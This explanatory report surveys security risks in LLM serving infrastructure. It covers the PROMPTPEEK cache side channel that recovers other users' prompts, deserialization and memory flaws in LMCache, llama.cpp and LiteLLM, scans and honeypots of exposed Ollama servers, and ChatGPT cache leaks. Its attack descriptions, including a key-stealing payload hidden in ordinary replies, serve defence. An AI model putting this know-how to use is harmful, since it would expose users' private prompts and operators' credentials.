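PROMPTPEEK, an attack that Wu and colleagues developed, relies on the order of replies, which is easier to detect than small differences in timing. SGLang's default scheduler first serves the waiting requests whose opening text has the longest match in the cache. The attacker sends several guesses for the next token, and the server answers the correct one ahead of its turn.

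Wu and colleagues tested the attack on SGLang with the model Llama2-13B and one graphics processor. They reported success rates of 95% when the attacker knew nothing about the prompt, 99% when the attacker knew the template and wanted the private details, and 98% when the attacker knew the details and wanted the template. These rates include prompts recovered only in part. Complete recoveries were less common:

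| Kind of prompt | Recovered in full, nothing known | Guesses per prompt | Details recovered in full, template known | Guesses per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template with blanks (180 prompts) | 31% | 4,843 | 94% | 3,115 |
| Role for the model to play (153) | 78% | 1,502 | 99% | 1,234 |
| Single instruction (1,000) | 90% | 2,183 | 99.7% | 948 |

Recovering only part of a prompt can still do harm. The attack obtained a monthly income and a list of household expenses from one long budgeting prompt. It recovered the user's sex, age, weight and height from a fitness template in 60 guesses.

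More than 90% of tokens took fewer than ten guesses, so most of the guesses went to a few unusual words. One fragment of "Frankish" took 4,093 guesses without background knowledge and 24 with it. In *OptiLeak*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) concentrated on such words and used reinforcement learning to train a model to guess them. They argue that earlier studies understated the danger because their attacks needed so many guesses.

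The conditions in the table favoured the attacker. Only one other person used the server, and the totals leave out the extra requests that PROMPTPEEK sends to make the order of replies readable. In a separate test with more users, the length of text recovered stayed steady up to about 200 people and then fell sharply, because new requests pushed the target text out of the cache. An attacker also cannot normally choose a victim without knowing something distinctive about them, such as the template a colleague uses.

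### The price of separate caches

The surest defence is to stop customers from sharing cache entries. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) notes that, since version 0.9, vLLM has let an operator attach a salt to each request. A salt is an extra value that the server includes when it looks for matching text, so requests with different salts never match, even if their words are identical.

Keeping each user's cache separate makes the server repeat work. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) found that in one collection of real chats, 25% of the cached material could be reused between users, compared with 7% within one user's requests. Full separation increased the time to the first token by 2.3% to 8.9% with a 13-billion-parameter model and by 8.3% to 38.9% with a 70-billion-parameter model. Customers would hardly notice the smaller delays, but a provider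 with a large model and heavily repeated prompts has a reason to keep sharing.

That paper therefore proposes separating only sensitive text, and *CachePrune* (2026) takes a similar approach. Both require the server to recognise what is sensitive. A card number is easy to identify, but a sentence about an unannounced merger may contain no personal data. *CacheSolidarity* (2026), which also proposes selective sharing, measured sensitive content with a program that detects personal information and would miss such a sentence.

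Wu and colleagues suggest limiting how many requests a customer can send and hiding signs of cache use. The scheduler could also ignore matches that are only one token longer, which would force an attacker to guess several tokens at once.

### Commercial services

These experiments show that the weaknesses exist in software a company could be running, but not that an attack on a particular company would succeed, since customers seldom know which inference server the company uses or how the company has configured it. Zhao and colleagues tested only their own machines, and they expect the severity elsewhere to depend on how a provider groups requests, limits their rate and monitors its servers.

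An attacker guessing prompts on a large service must also get each guess to the machine that holds the victim's text. Wu and colleagues did not test this on a public cloud. Spreading requests over many machines hinders the attacker, but a provider removes much of that obstacle if it sends similar prompts to the same machine to save work. Heavy traffic also interferes with timing, which is the subject of *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (2026).

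*From Models to Services* (2026) describes an audit in the second half of 2024 in which Gu and colleagues tested 17 companies that sold access to models. The researchers detected prompt caching at eight, seven of which shared the cache between users. The timing signal was therefore still detectable over real networks with real traffic. But checking for a known prompt is much easier than reconstructing another user's unknown prompt, and providers may have changed their systems since.

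Separating customers by account also leaves a gap, because it does not protect customers who share an account from each other (*Where the Savings Go*, 2026). If a gateway sends several companies' requests through one supplier account, those companies share a cache again. According to a summary by Promptfoo, which sells security tests for AI applications, the study *KeyPooling* observed this kind of cache reuse in five gateway configurations. The researchers had pooled the accounts deliberately, so the result shows that the gap exists but not how many gateways have it.

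## Vulnerability reports on serving software and gateways

The experiments on shared servers used requests that any customer may send, but many published reports on serving software describe a simpler failure, in which a program carries out commands from unauthorised people or uses data it should have checked. The finder or the software's developers write these reports to tell operators which versions contain a flaw, what an attacker could do with it and how to remove it. In three cases from autumn 2026, the cache program LMCache unpacked messages unsafely, llama.cpp wrote outside its reserved memory, and the gateway LiteLLM failed to check what its users were allowed to do.

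### Messages that run code when a program unpacks them

Programs that exchange data over a network convert it to bytes, and the receiver rebuilds the data from them in a step called deserialization. A plain format such as JSON can describe only simple data such as numbers, text and lists, so the receiver can rebuild it without running any code from the sender. Python's own format, pickle, can describe almost any Python object because it includes instructions for rebuilding the object, and these can call functions. An attacker can therefore write bytes that make the receiver start a program of the attacker's choice. The program starts during deserialization, so it is too late to inspect the object afterwards.

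LMCache speeds up inference servers such as vLLM by storing the KV cache outside them. In multiprocess mode, it runs as a separate server that several inference processes can share. If the travel agency ran its assistant on four machines, one could process the page of standing instructions and the other three could reuse the result from the cache server.

The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) explains the flaw, CVE-2026-105192. The port that inference processes use to reach the cache server had no authentication, and one type of message contained a pickled object. The server unpacked this object while reading the message, before checking the message's type. Anyone who could connect could therefore run code with a single message. That code would run as root, the account with full rights inside the container, in the project's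 official container images.

A researcher at JFrog found the flaw, and the company published it on 7 October 2026, before a fix existed. Every stable release of the previous year contained it. The developers have since repaired it. According to *LMCache* (2026), a record of the 16 October advisory by the threat-tracking company OffSeq, version 0.5.6 replaces pickle with a plain data format and accepts only types on a fixed list. The example set-ups now listen only on the local machine, and the containers no longer run as root. OffSeq does not list a login requirement among the changes, so operators still have reason to block untrusted access to the port.

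Other parts of LMCache may need the same protection. vuln.today's *Lmcache*, a list of the program's known flaws, includes four more from 7 October with no patch recorded. Three involve missing authentication and one is a server-side request forgery. Operators should let only trusted machines reach LMCache's network services until they have confirmed a fix for each flaw.

Unsafe deserialization has been found in many serving programs. LightLLM, another inference server, has two critical flaws of this type on record, in *CVE-2026-26220* from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, and in OffSeq's *CVE-2026-90919* (2026). Its operators should likewise keep its internal ports off open networks. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* traced a series of such flaws in vLLM, SGLang and software from Meta, NVIDIA and Microsoft. All of them combined pickle with ZeroMQ, the messaging library that LMCache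 also uses. The pattern spread because developers copied code files between projects.

Oligo sells security software, but public bodies have recorded further cases. CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates vulnerability disclosure, described two flaws in SGLang, both fixed in version 0.5.10, and advised maintainers to avoid pickle altogether. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14890* (2026) describes another, from July 2026, in an optional SGLang feature that evidently still used pickle.

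### A write outside the reserved memory

llama.cpp runs language models on a wide variety of hardware, including ordinary computers. It is written in C and C++, languages that leave it to the programmer to keep every read and write inside the memory reserved for it. Suppose the program has reserved addresses 1,000 to 1,999 for a table of numbers. It must refuse a request to write at address 950, because other data is stored there, perhaps including the location of the code to run next. An attacker who can overwrite that location may be able to take over the program.

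ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) describes a flaw in llama.cpp's remote computing component. Halo Security, a firm that sells monitoring of exposed systems, explains that this component distributes heavy computation over several machines in a network. One machine sends another blocks of numbers and commands for handling them. When the destination block contained no elements, the component failed to prevent writes outside the reserved memory. An attacker without an account could use this to crash the server or run code on it. The catalogue published the flaw on 26 November 2026. It affects builds from b11450 up to, but not including, b12658, so operators need b12658 or later.

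Operating systems normally place a program's data at unpredictable addresses so an attacker does not know where to write. This component weakened that protection because a client could ask where its blocks began. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-34159* (2026) describes an earlier flaw in which the same component skipped its range checks in one special case, and such disclosures defeated the protection completely. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-39909* (2026) describes another flaw, in which the component kept using memory it had already released.

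These errors return in later builds. The developers fixed the two earlier flaws in b8492 and b8585, well before b11450 introduced the November one, so an operator who installed every update would have removed two flaws and later installed a third.

### A gateway that any user could take over

Unlike the other two programs, LiteLLM requires a login. *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* (Palmer, 2026) reports two flaws in LiteLLM that the security company Check Point described on 13 October. An attacker needed an account on the gateway to exploit either flaw, but any account was enough. LiteLLM 1.83.9 and later versions fix both.

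The first, CVE-2026-35029, was a missing permission check. By default, a LiteLLM user may call models and manage their own keys, while a full administrator may use every function of the gateway, according to Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM*. The gateway did not check the caller's role at one administrative function, so an ordinary user could change the settings of the running gateway. Those settings let the user make the gateway load a Python program from cloud storage, and so run code on the server.

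CVE-2026-59823 was a server-side request forgery vulnerability in LiteLLM, a gateway that must include a supplier's key in each request it sends to that supplier. Users could redirect these requests, which exposed the keys.

Suppose the travel agency buys models from three suppliers through one gateway. A trainee with a chat account, or a thief with the trainee's password, could have obtained the keys to all three. The keys would work from any computer unless a supplier restricts where customers may use them. Updating the gateway stops further theft but leaves the stolen keys valid, so the agency would have to replace them at each supplier. Check Point recommends replacing the keys if there is any sign that an unauthorised user reached the gateway before the update.

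Someone who can run code on the gateway controls the traffic as well as the keys, and can try to reach the rest of the company's systems. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026), written for the cloud security company Wiz, describes a route from LiteLLM to the credentials the server uses in its owner's cloud account. The route combined two further flaws, one that let a caller bypass the login and another that let a logged-in user run code as root.

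The need for an account is also a weaker barrier than it seems, because an attacker could sometimes get in without stealing a password. Wiz scanned about 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the internet and found that nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no login. Wiz sells protection for such systems, and the figure does not cover gateways inside company networks.

### Software written for a private network

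LMCache and the llama.cpp component do not authenticate incoming connections, because their developers expected connections only from the owner's other machines. This design is reasonable for a single computer or a sealed network, and it saves time on traffic that has to be fast. It becomes dangerous when the network is less private than the developers assumed.

An operator can cause this without making an obvious mistake. LMCache's server listens only on its own machine by default, but sharing a cache between machines requires an address that the others can reach. The project's example for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers on many machines, started the server so that it listened on every network interface, and anyone who copied the example got the same setting.

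vLLM had a similar problem in 2025, described in an advisory that Miggo, a security company, reproduces. The operator could give a private address for an internal connection, but PyTorch, the machine learning library underneath, listened on every interface regardless. PyTorch's developers replied that this was intentional, so vLLM added its own restriction. An operator who had followed the instructions would still have left the connection open.

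The explanation fails for LiteLLM, a gateway built to take requests from many people, with accounts, roles and permission checks for that purpose. Moving it to a private network would have kept out strangers but not the trainee. Some flaws in inference servers are also in the user-facing parts. One memory error in llama.cpp was in the web server that accepts ordinary requests, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43631*. Another inference server, LMDeploy, fetched images from addresses it was given without checking whether they belonged to an internal network, according to SC Media's *LMDeploy vulnerability exploited, highlighting AI infrastructure risks*.

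In all three main cases, the program gave too much power to anyone who had passed one barrier. That barrier was the edge of the network for LMCache and llama.cpp, and the login page for LiteLLM.

### What a score of 9.8 leaves out

The LMCache flaw scores 9.8 because it has the worst value on all but one item of version 3.1 of the severity scale. The exception is that its effects count as staying within the vulnerable component. The figure for ease of attack is 3.89, the same as for the vLLM flaw that scored 7.5. A high loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability gives

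6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56)³] ≈ 5.87

for damage. The sum, 9.76, rounds up to 9.8.

JFrog calculated this score for a server with an address that other machines can reach. On a default installation, an attacker must already be on the same machine. If that requires an ordinary user account, the figure for ease of attack falls to

8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 ≈ 1.83,

where 0.55 is the value for local access and 0.62 the value for an ordinary account. The total is then 7.8. When LMCache runs inside a single vLLM process, it does not open the port at all and nobody can attack it this way. The same version of the same program can therefore deserve 9.8, 7.8 or no score, depending on how the operator starts it.

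Many of the highest severity scores in serving software are for flaws in optional parts. LMDeploy can divide the work on a request between machines. Action1's *CVE-2026-76850* rates a deserialization flaw in this mode 9.8, but installations that do not use the mode are unaffected. OSV's *GHSA-x3m8-f7g5-qhm7* (2025) covers a similar flaw in vLLM's connection to Mooncake, a separate program that moves cached data between machines.

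| Flaw | Score | Installations at risk | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCache, October 2026 | 9.8 | Separate cache server that other machines can reach | The Hacker News |
| LMDeploy, 2026 | 9.8 | Those that divide each request between machines | Action1 |
| llama.cpp, November 2026 | 9.3 | Those that run the remote computing component where an attacker can reach it | ThreatRoundup |
| SGLang, July 2026 | 9.1 | Those with one optional feature switched on and reachable | INCIBE |
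| vLLM, March 2025 | 9.0 | Those set up to use Mooncake | OSV |

The score does not reflect how many installations meet these conditions, so a flaw in a rarely used mode can score higher than one that affects every user of the program.

The scores in the table are not quite comparable either. The 9.3 for llama.cpp comes from version 4.0 of the scale, which uses a different method. The llama.cpp and LMCache entries both describe an easy attack over a network that requires no account and completely compromises the affected server. Assessors also make different assumptions about the attacker. The score in the vLLM advisory is based on an attacker on a neighbouring network who already has some access, while the LMCache score is based on one who has no prior access and could be anywhere.

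The Exploit Prediction Scoring System, a separate measure, estimates how likely attackers are to use a flaw within 30 days (OffSeq, *CVE-2026-10813*, 2026). vuln.today gives the LMCache flaw 0.7%. Only one of the site's six LMCache entries had published attack code. That entry, a weakness in how the program identifies cached images and similar data, has a severity score of 1.1. The estimate is about attackers in general, so 0.7% is little reassurance to an operator whose cache server is open to the internet.

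### Defences

A safe data format removes unsafe deserialization. After LMCache's change, unpacking a malicious message no longer runs the sender's code, but the message can still contain wrong values, so developers must check them. In the llama.cpp case, attackers sent numbers and commands rather than programs and exploited a missing range check.

Internal ports need authentication too. If LMCache's port had required a login, and the server had checked it before unpacking any data, an attacker would have needed a stolen credential as well as network access. LiteLLM's login was not enough because the program did not consistently check what logged-in users were allowed to do. Check Point therefore advises companies to test that restricted users cannot exceed their permissions, to remove unused accounts and to include gateways in their security tests.

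Network separation protects against flaws that nobody has found yet. Operators can keep internal services on the local machine or on a closed network and use a firewall to admit only the machines that need them. This reduces the number of possible attackers, but any machine that can still connect to a vulnerable LMCache server can run code on it. Blocking unnecessary outgoing connections also helps. In the LMDeploy flaw with the score of 9.8, the attacker directed the server to connect to a machine the attacker controlled, which then sent the malicious data. A rule that blocked only incoming traffic to the internal port would not have stopped that connection.

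Updating is the only one of these measures that removes a known flaw from software already in use. Speed matters because attackers can also read published reports. Updates can introduce new flaws, and criminals have published malicious package releases that steal keys, but a long delay leaves a publicly known flaw in place. Until the update is installed, running the program without administrator rights limits the damage an attacker can do.

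### From a reported flaw to an attack

A good vulnerability report proves that particular versions of a program contained a particular flaw. The strongest confirmation is usually a fix from the developers, who have no reason to help a security company advertise. JFrog, Check Point and Wiz all sell protection, but changes in LMCache and LiteLLM show that the developers accepted the flaws JFrog and Check Point reported. A single GitHub account posted six other reports about LMCache on 6 October, and the developers had confirmed none of them when The Hacker News wrote about them the next day.

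None of this shows that anyone has exploited a flaw. vuln.today found no public attack code for CVE-2026-105192, and ThreatRoundup notes that the llama.cpp flaw is not on the list of exploited flaws kept by CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency. But a flaw's absence from the list does not rule out attacks. JFrog's advisory gave operators no way to tell whether someone had already broken into their LMCache server, so a victim might not know there was anything to report.

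Evidence of attacks has to come from other observations, and it exists for some related flaws. SC Media reports that attackers were using LMDeploy's image-fetching flaw. *LiteLLM LiteLLM* (Torres, 2026) describes three later LiteLLM flaws. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, lists all three as exploited on the basis of public reports, the first since 26 November. CISA and its European counterpart had listed none of them. The fixes are in releases such as 1.88.6 and 1.91.5, so an operator who updated only to 1.83.9 in response to Check Point's findings may need to update again.

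The number of reports is also a poor measure of danger, because it rises when more people look. Wiz used Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code to search LiteLLM's source for its two flaws. *Keeping up with AI* (Olson, Murphy and Patro, 2026) describes the effect on Valkey, an open-source database. Its maintainers published five security advisories in the project's first 21 months and seven in the first eight months of 2026. Within two weeks, three researchers independently reported the same memory error in a rarely used debugging feature.

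## Internet scans and decoy servers

Researchers use internet scans to count the servers that strangers can reach, and decoy servers, called honeypots, to learn what strangers do when they find one. Vulnerability reports don't provide this information. A scan contacts a large number of addresses and records which programs respond, while a honeypot imitates a real server and records every visit. Most of this work concerns Ollama, a popular program for running open models on one's own computer, because it comes without a login.

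### How a scan recognises a service

Hou and colleagues found their total of 320,102 services through FOFA, a search engine that indexes internet addresses and the services running on them, instead of scanning the internet themselves. For each of 15 programs, they listed features that identify it, such as its port (the numbered channel on which it accepts connections), the title of its web page or its icon. Ollama, for example, normally uses port 11434 and returns the text "Ollama is running". They searched for these features, checked samples of the results by hand and narrowed any query that returned unrelated sites. In the revised version of their study, *Mapping the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2026), they estimate that 2.8% of the matches were still wrong.

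On 20 April 2025 the queries returned 155,423 entries for Ollama, almost half the total. The chat interfaces Open WebUI and Jan followed with 37,242 and 28,445, while vLLM had only 6,077.

Some of these services may have nothing to do with language models. Jupyter Notebook (24,531 entries) lets people write and run Python in a browser, and students and scientists use it for many kinds of work. FastAPI (4,526 entries) is a general toolkit for building web services. Together they make up 9% of the total, and a port number or page title cannot show whether a model is running behind them.

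Multiple entries can also lead to the same machine. One domain had 6,206 entries that led to just two addresses. Hou and colleagues suspect that automated, template-based hosting produced such clusters.

### Servers that answer without a login

A service in the index may still ask visitors for a password. To find out, the team took 158 request addresses from the programs' documentation and contacted them without credentials. They began with random samples and calculated the size from

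n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 384,

where 1.96 corresponds to a confidence level of 95%, 0.5 is the most cautious guess at the share of servers that will answer, and 0.05 is the margin of error.

The first version of the study reported that 309 of 384 Ollama servers had answered, or 80%. In the revised version, the same 309 answers come from a sample of 877, which lowers the share to 35%. The team also found that 175 of the answers were stock replies without real content. Excluding them leaves 134 servers, or about 15%. The researchers then tested all 155,423 entries and got answers from 22,831. The 80% figure is therefore obsolete. Its margin of error of five percentage points allowed only for chance in drawing the sample, not for a wrong sample size or meaningless replies.

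| Program | Entries | Answered without a login | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | 155,423 | 22,831 | 14.7% |
| llama.cpp | 4,234 | 319 | 7.5% |
| Jupyter Notebook | 24,531 | 1,626 | 6.6% |
| ComfyUI | 15,219 | 871 | 5.7% |
| Jan | 28,445 | 523 | 1.8% |
| vLLM | 6,077 | 19 | 0.3% |
| Open WebUI | 37,242 | 7 | 0.02% |

The team left out FastAPI and one other program because their request addresses vary between installations. For the remaining 13 programs, the counts add up to about 26,300 open services among 311,810 entries, or 8%.

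Most of the Ollama servers that answered gave their version number and the models they were running. Only about 300 answered at the addresses for generating text, which may be partly because the researchers sent only harmless, read-only requests. For *Ollama Drama* (2025), the scanning company Censys looked up the models on each of 10,600 Ollama servers and sent two questions to every model. About 1,500 servers replied, so a server that shows strangers its list of models will not necessarily run them on request.

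Scans can also turn up traces of an attack. ComfyUI, a program for generating images, may expose its job history to strangers. In one server's history, Hou and colleagues found a job with hidden code meant to give an outsider control of the machine. The history also recorded an error, so the attempt may have failed.

### Why the counts of Ollama servers disagree

*OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) cites a count of nearly 20,000 Ollama servers from Shodan, another search engine for connected devices, and an earlier count of 152,137 from Xu and colleagues. Shodan's figure is close to a snapshot of what was reachable at the time, whereas Xu and colleagues added up every server they saw over 362 days.

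Both counts can be right. Suppose that 20,000 servers are reachable on any given day. Of these, 5,000 run all year, while the other 15,000 run for a month before their owners switch them off and 15,000 new ones take their place. A snapshot finds 20,000 servers in every month of the year. A cumulative count after m months finds

5,000 + 15,000 × m,

which is 20,000 after one month and 185,000 after twelve. Changing addresses have the same effect. If all 20,000 owners kept their servers running, but internet providers gave 15,000 of them a new address every month, a researcher who counted addresses would again arrive at 185,000.

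*Silent Brothers*, a joint study by Censys and SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, found this pattern in real data. Over 293 days, the scans recorded 175,108 Ollama hosts, but 36% appeared only once. About 23,000 hosts appeared more than 100 times and accounted for three-quarters of all observations. This persistent group is about as large as Shodan's count.

Snapshots also count other researchers' decoys. In September 2025 Censys found Ollama on 21,100 hosts in one day. More than half were in a single Amazon network, where over 70% of the hosts ran 49 or more services each. At Hetzner, the next largest provider, no host ran more than 26. Few owners would run 49 unrelated services on one machine, but a decoy can use them to attract many kinds of attacker. Censys removed all hosts with more than 45 services, which halved the count.

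The FOFA figure is harder to interpret. Only 32,355 of its Ollama entries, about a fifth, were on Ollama's usual port, compared with nearly three-quarters of the servers Censys kept. Hou and colleagues received responses from 22,831 entries, which is close to the snapshot counts, so many of the others were probably out of date, protected servers or imitations.

Later counts vary just as widely. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) reports a scan from February 2026. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, from the personal blog insecurestack, gives a round figure. The highest count is from the security company Cyera, as reported in ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026).

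| Source | Basis | Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | Index entries, April 2025 | 155,423 |
| Hou and colleagues | Entries that answered without a login | 22,831 |
| Censys | One day, September 2025 | 21,100, or 10,600 without suspected decoys |
| SentinelLABS | Cumulative, 293 days | 175,108 |
| Xu and colleagues | Cumulative, 362 days | 152,137 |
| LeakIX | Servers without a login, February 2026 | 12,269 |
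| insecurestack | Servers facing the internet | 25,000 |
| Cyera | Servers said to be at risk, May 2026 | Over 300,000 |

The lower figures agree fairly well. At any one time in 2025 and 2026, probably between 10,000 and 25,000 Ollama servers were open to the internet. Cyera's number is far above that range and would make more sense as a cumulative count or a count of index entries.

Most of these figures come from companies that sell scanning or protection, which tend to describe the danger in broad terms. SentinelLABS, for instance, rates servers that can use tools as the most serious risk and found that 48% of hosts advertised this ability. But a model may be able to request tools even if its owner has never connected any, and the scan did not test whether any tool worked.

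### What visitors to a decoy ask

Elzer and colleagues built Ollure, a decoy that imitates an Ollama server but has no model behind it. They timed a real server so that the decoy could match its response times, including a wait of nearly a minute when a real server would have to load another model. A simple version gave fixed replies, while a more elaborate one remembered what each visitor had done, updated its list of models accordingly and could solve basic sums. The team ran one of each on a commercial cloud in Frankfurt and on a university network, for 84 days from 29 June 2026.

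The four decoys recorded 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses.

| Kind of request | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the version or the models | 230,841 | 79.4% |
| Sending text to a model | 56,063 | 19.3% |
| Downloading, creating, uploading or deleting models | 3,983 | 1.4% |

A handful of addresses sent much of the traffic. The typical address sent a decoy two or three requests, but one sent 63,690 to a single decoy, more than a fifth of all the requests the team recorded. About 65% of the addresses contacted only one of the four decoys.

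Most of the prompts were also tests. At the main address for generating text, about 60% of requests contained an arithmetic problem such as seven times eight. Others asked the model to repeat a number, reverse a string of letters or name itself. The senders were probably checking whether a working model was there and how good it was. Only 19 prompts asked for plainly harmful content such as a drug recipe, so jailbreak attempts were rare.

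The sums matter for the design of decoys. In *InferD*, Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026) describe a decoy that answers only from prepared texts. They accept that a question requiring reasoning can expose it, but expect few visitors to ask one. Ollure's records suggest that such questions are common among visitors who send prompts. A decoy that cannot answer them may lose its more careful visitors before they attempt anything serious.

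HIVE-AI, a smaller study that Yáñez and Tobón published in September 2026, imitated five services, including Ollama and those of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Elzer and colleagues, it collected 16,682 attack requests from 1,229 addresses at one site in 20 days. Its main purpose was to test a system that uses language models to analyse the recorded attacks and protects those models from prompt injections in the recordings.

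HIVE-AI's rate of about 830 requests a day is close to Ollure's average of 870 per decoy, but this is probably a coincidence, since Ollure's individual decoys ranged from 240 to 1,860 a day. InferD imitated 14 services on one server and recorded 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses in eight weeks, or about 430 a day. These rates vary too much for any of them to be a good forecast for a particular company's server.

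### Attempts to get further

The few requests that tried to change something are better evidence of what visitors wanted. Most were for downloads, with 3,832 requests coming from only 45 addresses. Many used made-up model names, apparently to test whether the server would accept the command. Another 501 asked for "abliterated" models, which have weights altered so that they no longer refuse requests. A visitor who succeeded could have run such a model on the owner's hardware and electricity.

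Other visitors tried to read files on the server. In 55 requests, they replaced the model name with a path to a file, such as one that might hold cloud credentials, private login keys or the list of user accounts. Ollama has had a known flaw that allowed this.

Request forgery took a similar form, with an internet address in place of a model's name. Some addresses belonged to the server's internal network or to the service that gives cloud machines their credentials. Others belonged to outside machines that would record the contact, confirming that the forgery had worked.

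A third group misused the function for creating models. Some requests contained scripts meant to mine cryptocurrency on the server. In 29 cases, visitors tried to create a model under the name of a well-known official one, which could lead the owner to use an altered model unknowingly. In another 27 requests, visitors tried to insert a message asking for a Bitcoin donation. One visitor gave a model the personality of a small dragon and instructed it to recruit students for a supposed research institute.

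The most elaborate attack in these studies targeted InferD's imitation of the gateway LiteLLM. Three addresses sent 601 requests containing a hidden program, which Hammouchi and Lenzini decoded but never ran. On a real server with a vulnerable version, it would have searched for about 80 named settings likely to hold secrets and for text matching the formats of some two dozen kinds of key. It would then have tried to use the server's cloud identity to open the owner's password stores. The program was designed to hide what it found in an ordinary-looking reply to the attacker's request, so a firewall that watches for unusual outgoing connections would have missed the theft. An extended version arrived three days after the first, which suggests that somebody was still developing it.

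### Who the visitors are, and what they cost

Decoys record what a visitor does, but the motive is often unclear. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* describes 91,403 sessions on Ollama decoys between October 2025 and January 2026. In one campaign, visitors tried to make the decoys contact outside machines. GreyNoise concluded that the visitors were probably security researchers or bug bounty hunters, because they used a standard testing service to confirm success. Visitors to Ollure used the same kind of service, so some of its "attacks" may also have come from bounty hunters.

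GreyNoise took another campaign more seriously. Two addresses produced 80,469 of the sessions in eleven days, which shows how far two machines can dominate a count of attacks. The same addresses tried the names of more than 70 models, including commercial ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Whoever ran them was probably looking for gateways that would pass a stranger's requests to a paid account. Both addresses had a long record of attacks on other software. GreyNoise sells data for blocking such addresses, but it published these two, so others can check their history.

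Scanners and decoys appear in each other's results. Censys had to remove thousands of suspected decoys from its count. A substantial share of InferD's visitors were known scanning services, so Elzer and colleagues do not treat every request as malicious.

None of these studies measures what the owner of an open server loses. Ollure had no files to steal and no neighbouring machines to attack, so it could not record what an intruder would do next. Scans find real servers but usually cannot show whether one belongs to a hobbyist or a hospital, or whether its model is valuable. SentinelLABS could not identify even the type of network for 16% to 19% of hosts. InferD's planted keys went unused throughout the study, unsurprisingly, because such a trap works only after somebody has stolen the key.

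Scans also miss servers inside company networks, where a stolen password or an infected laptop may be enough to reach them.

### A flaw or a choice

Ollama's missing login is listed as CVE-2025-63389 and also appears in China's vulnerability database. According to insecurestack, the security company Tenable gives unauthenticated access to Ollama the maximum severity score of 10.0. But Ollama's developers designed it to work without a login, and LeakIX reports that they have no plans to add one.

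A new Ollama installation accepts connections only from its own machine until the owner changes a setting, as SentinelLABS and Hammouchi and Lenzini both explain, although Hou and colleagues describe it as publicly accessible by default. Owners who want to share the server can put a reverse proxy with a login in front of it.

The case for calling Ollama's lack of a password a flaw starts with its instructions for serving several users, which tell owners to accept connections on every network interface. A careful owner who follows them cannot set a password in Ollama and must know that a second program is needed for that. Like LMCache, Ollama relies on a trusted network, and Hammouchi and Lenzini regard open servers as the predictable result.

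Ray is a system for spreading computing jobs over many machines. According to its documentation, the control panel has no login by design, and security relies on a firewall around the whole group of machines. The public vulnerability catalogue lists the open job system as CVE-2023-48022, an entry that Ray's maintainers dispute. In 2024 Oligo Security reported that attackers were exploiting it, and called the campaign, ShadowRay, the first known to target AI workloads. The software arguably worked as documented, but a system built to run submitted jobs will also run an attacker's jobs if nothing checks who submitted them.

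The classification affects how owners learn of the problem. Once it has a catalogue number, companies' security scanners check for it, and an owner who sees the warning can close the port. Owners still cannot apply the usual remedy of installing a corrected version, because none will exist while the developers keep the design. If everyone treats the problem as a configuration mistake, each owner has to discover it alone.

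A missing login also makes other flaws worse. Attackers could remotely exploit an earlier error in how Ollama handled file paths, with full administrator rights, in installations that accepted connections from anywhere. In May 2026 ThaiCERT warned of a newer flaw that lets a stranger read parts of the server's memory without logging in. Keeping the port closed to outsiders protects against both.

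The scan results suggest that whether a server requires a login depends more on the software's design than on the owner's care. The same people often install both Open WebUI and Ollama, yet only seven of 37,242 Open WebUI entries answered without a login, compared with about one in seven for Ollama. The comparison is rough because the researchers sent different requests to each program, but a gap that large is hard to explain by carelessness alone.

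## Incident reports from AI companies and their customers

Scans seldom identify a server's owner, and decoys hold nothing worth stealing. Reports of real incidents from companies and researchers fill part of this gap by naming the owner and describing the data at risk. In five of the seven cases below, which date from 2023 to 2026, an outside researcher found the weakness and told the company before publishing, so the reports more often describe what an attacker could have taken than what anyone took.

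### Two caches that mixed up customers

In March 2023 some ChatGPT users saw the titles of strangers' conversations in their own chat histories and posted screenshots on Reddit. OpenAI took the service offline for nearly ten hours, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says a bug leaked sensitive ChatGPT user data*. The company traced the leak to redis-py, an open-source library that connected its server to a cache of user information.

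The library kept a pool of connections to the cache and assigned one to each request. Suppose Ana asks for her account details and closes the page after the server has sent her request but before it has read the reply. The connection returns to the pool with Ana's reply still waiting in it. Ben's request then uses the same connection and receives the first waiting reply, which is Ana's. Usually this reply is the wrong type for Ben's request, and he sees an error message. But if Ben has also asked for account details, the server treats Ana's details as his.

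At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, OpenAI made a server change that caused far more requests to be cancelled partway. Over the next nine hours, the fault may have exposed the payment details of 1.2% of active ChatGPT Plus subscribers. These included names, addresses, and the last four digits and expiry date of a card, but never the full card number. OpenAI believes that strangers saw far fewer people's details, because they had to open a misdirected confirmation email or visit the subscription page during those hours.

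OpenAI sent the library's maintainers a patch and added a check that cached data belongs to the user who requested it. If that check had been in place from the start, the bug in the library would probably have caused only error messages.

Days later Gal Nagli, a bug bounty hunter, reported a problem with a different cache. *OpenAI quickly fixed account takeover bugs in ChatGPT* (Paganini, 2023) reproduces his explanation. Websites keep copies of files that are the same for every visitor, such as style sheets, to deliver them faster. An attacker could write a link that ChatGPT's cache handled as a request for a style sheet, while the application behind it handled the link as a request for the user's account details. When a logged-in user clicked the link, the cache stored the reply, which included an access token. The attacker could then open the same link, collect the token and take over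 the account.

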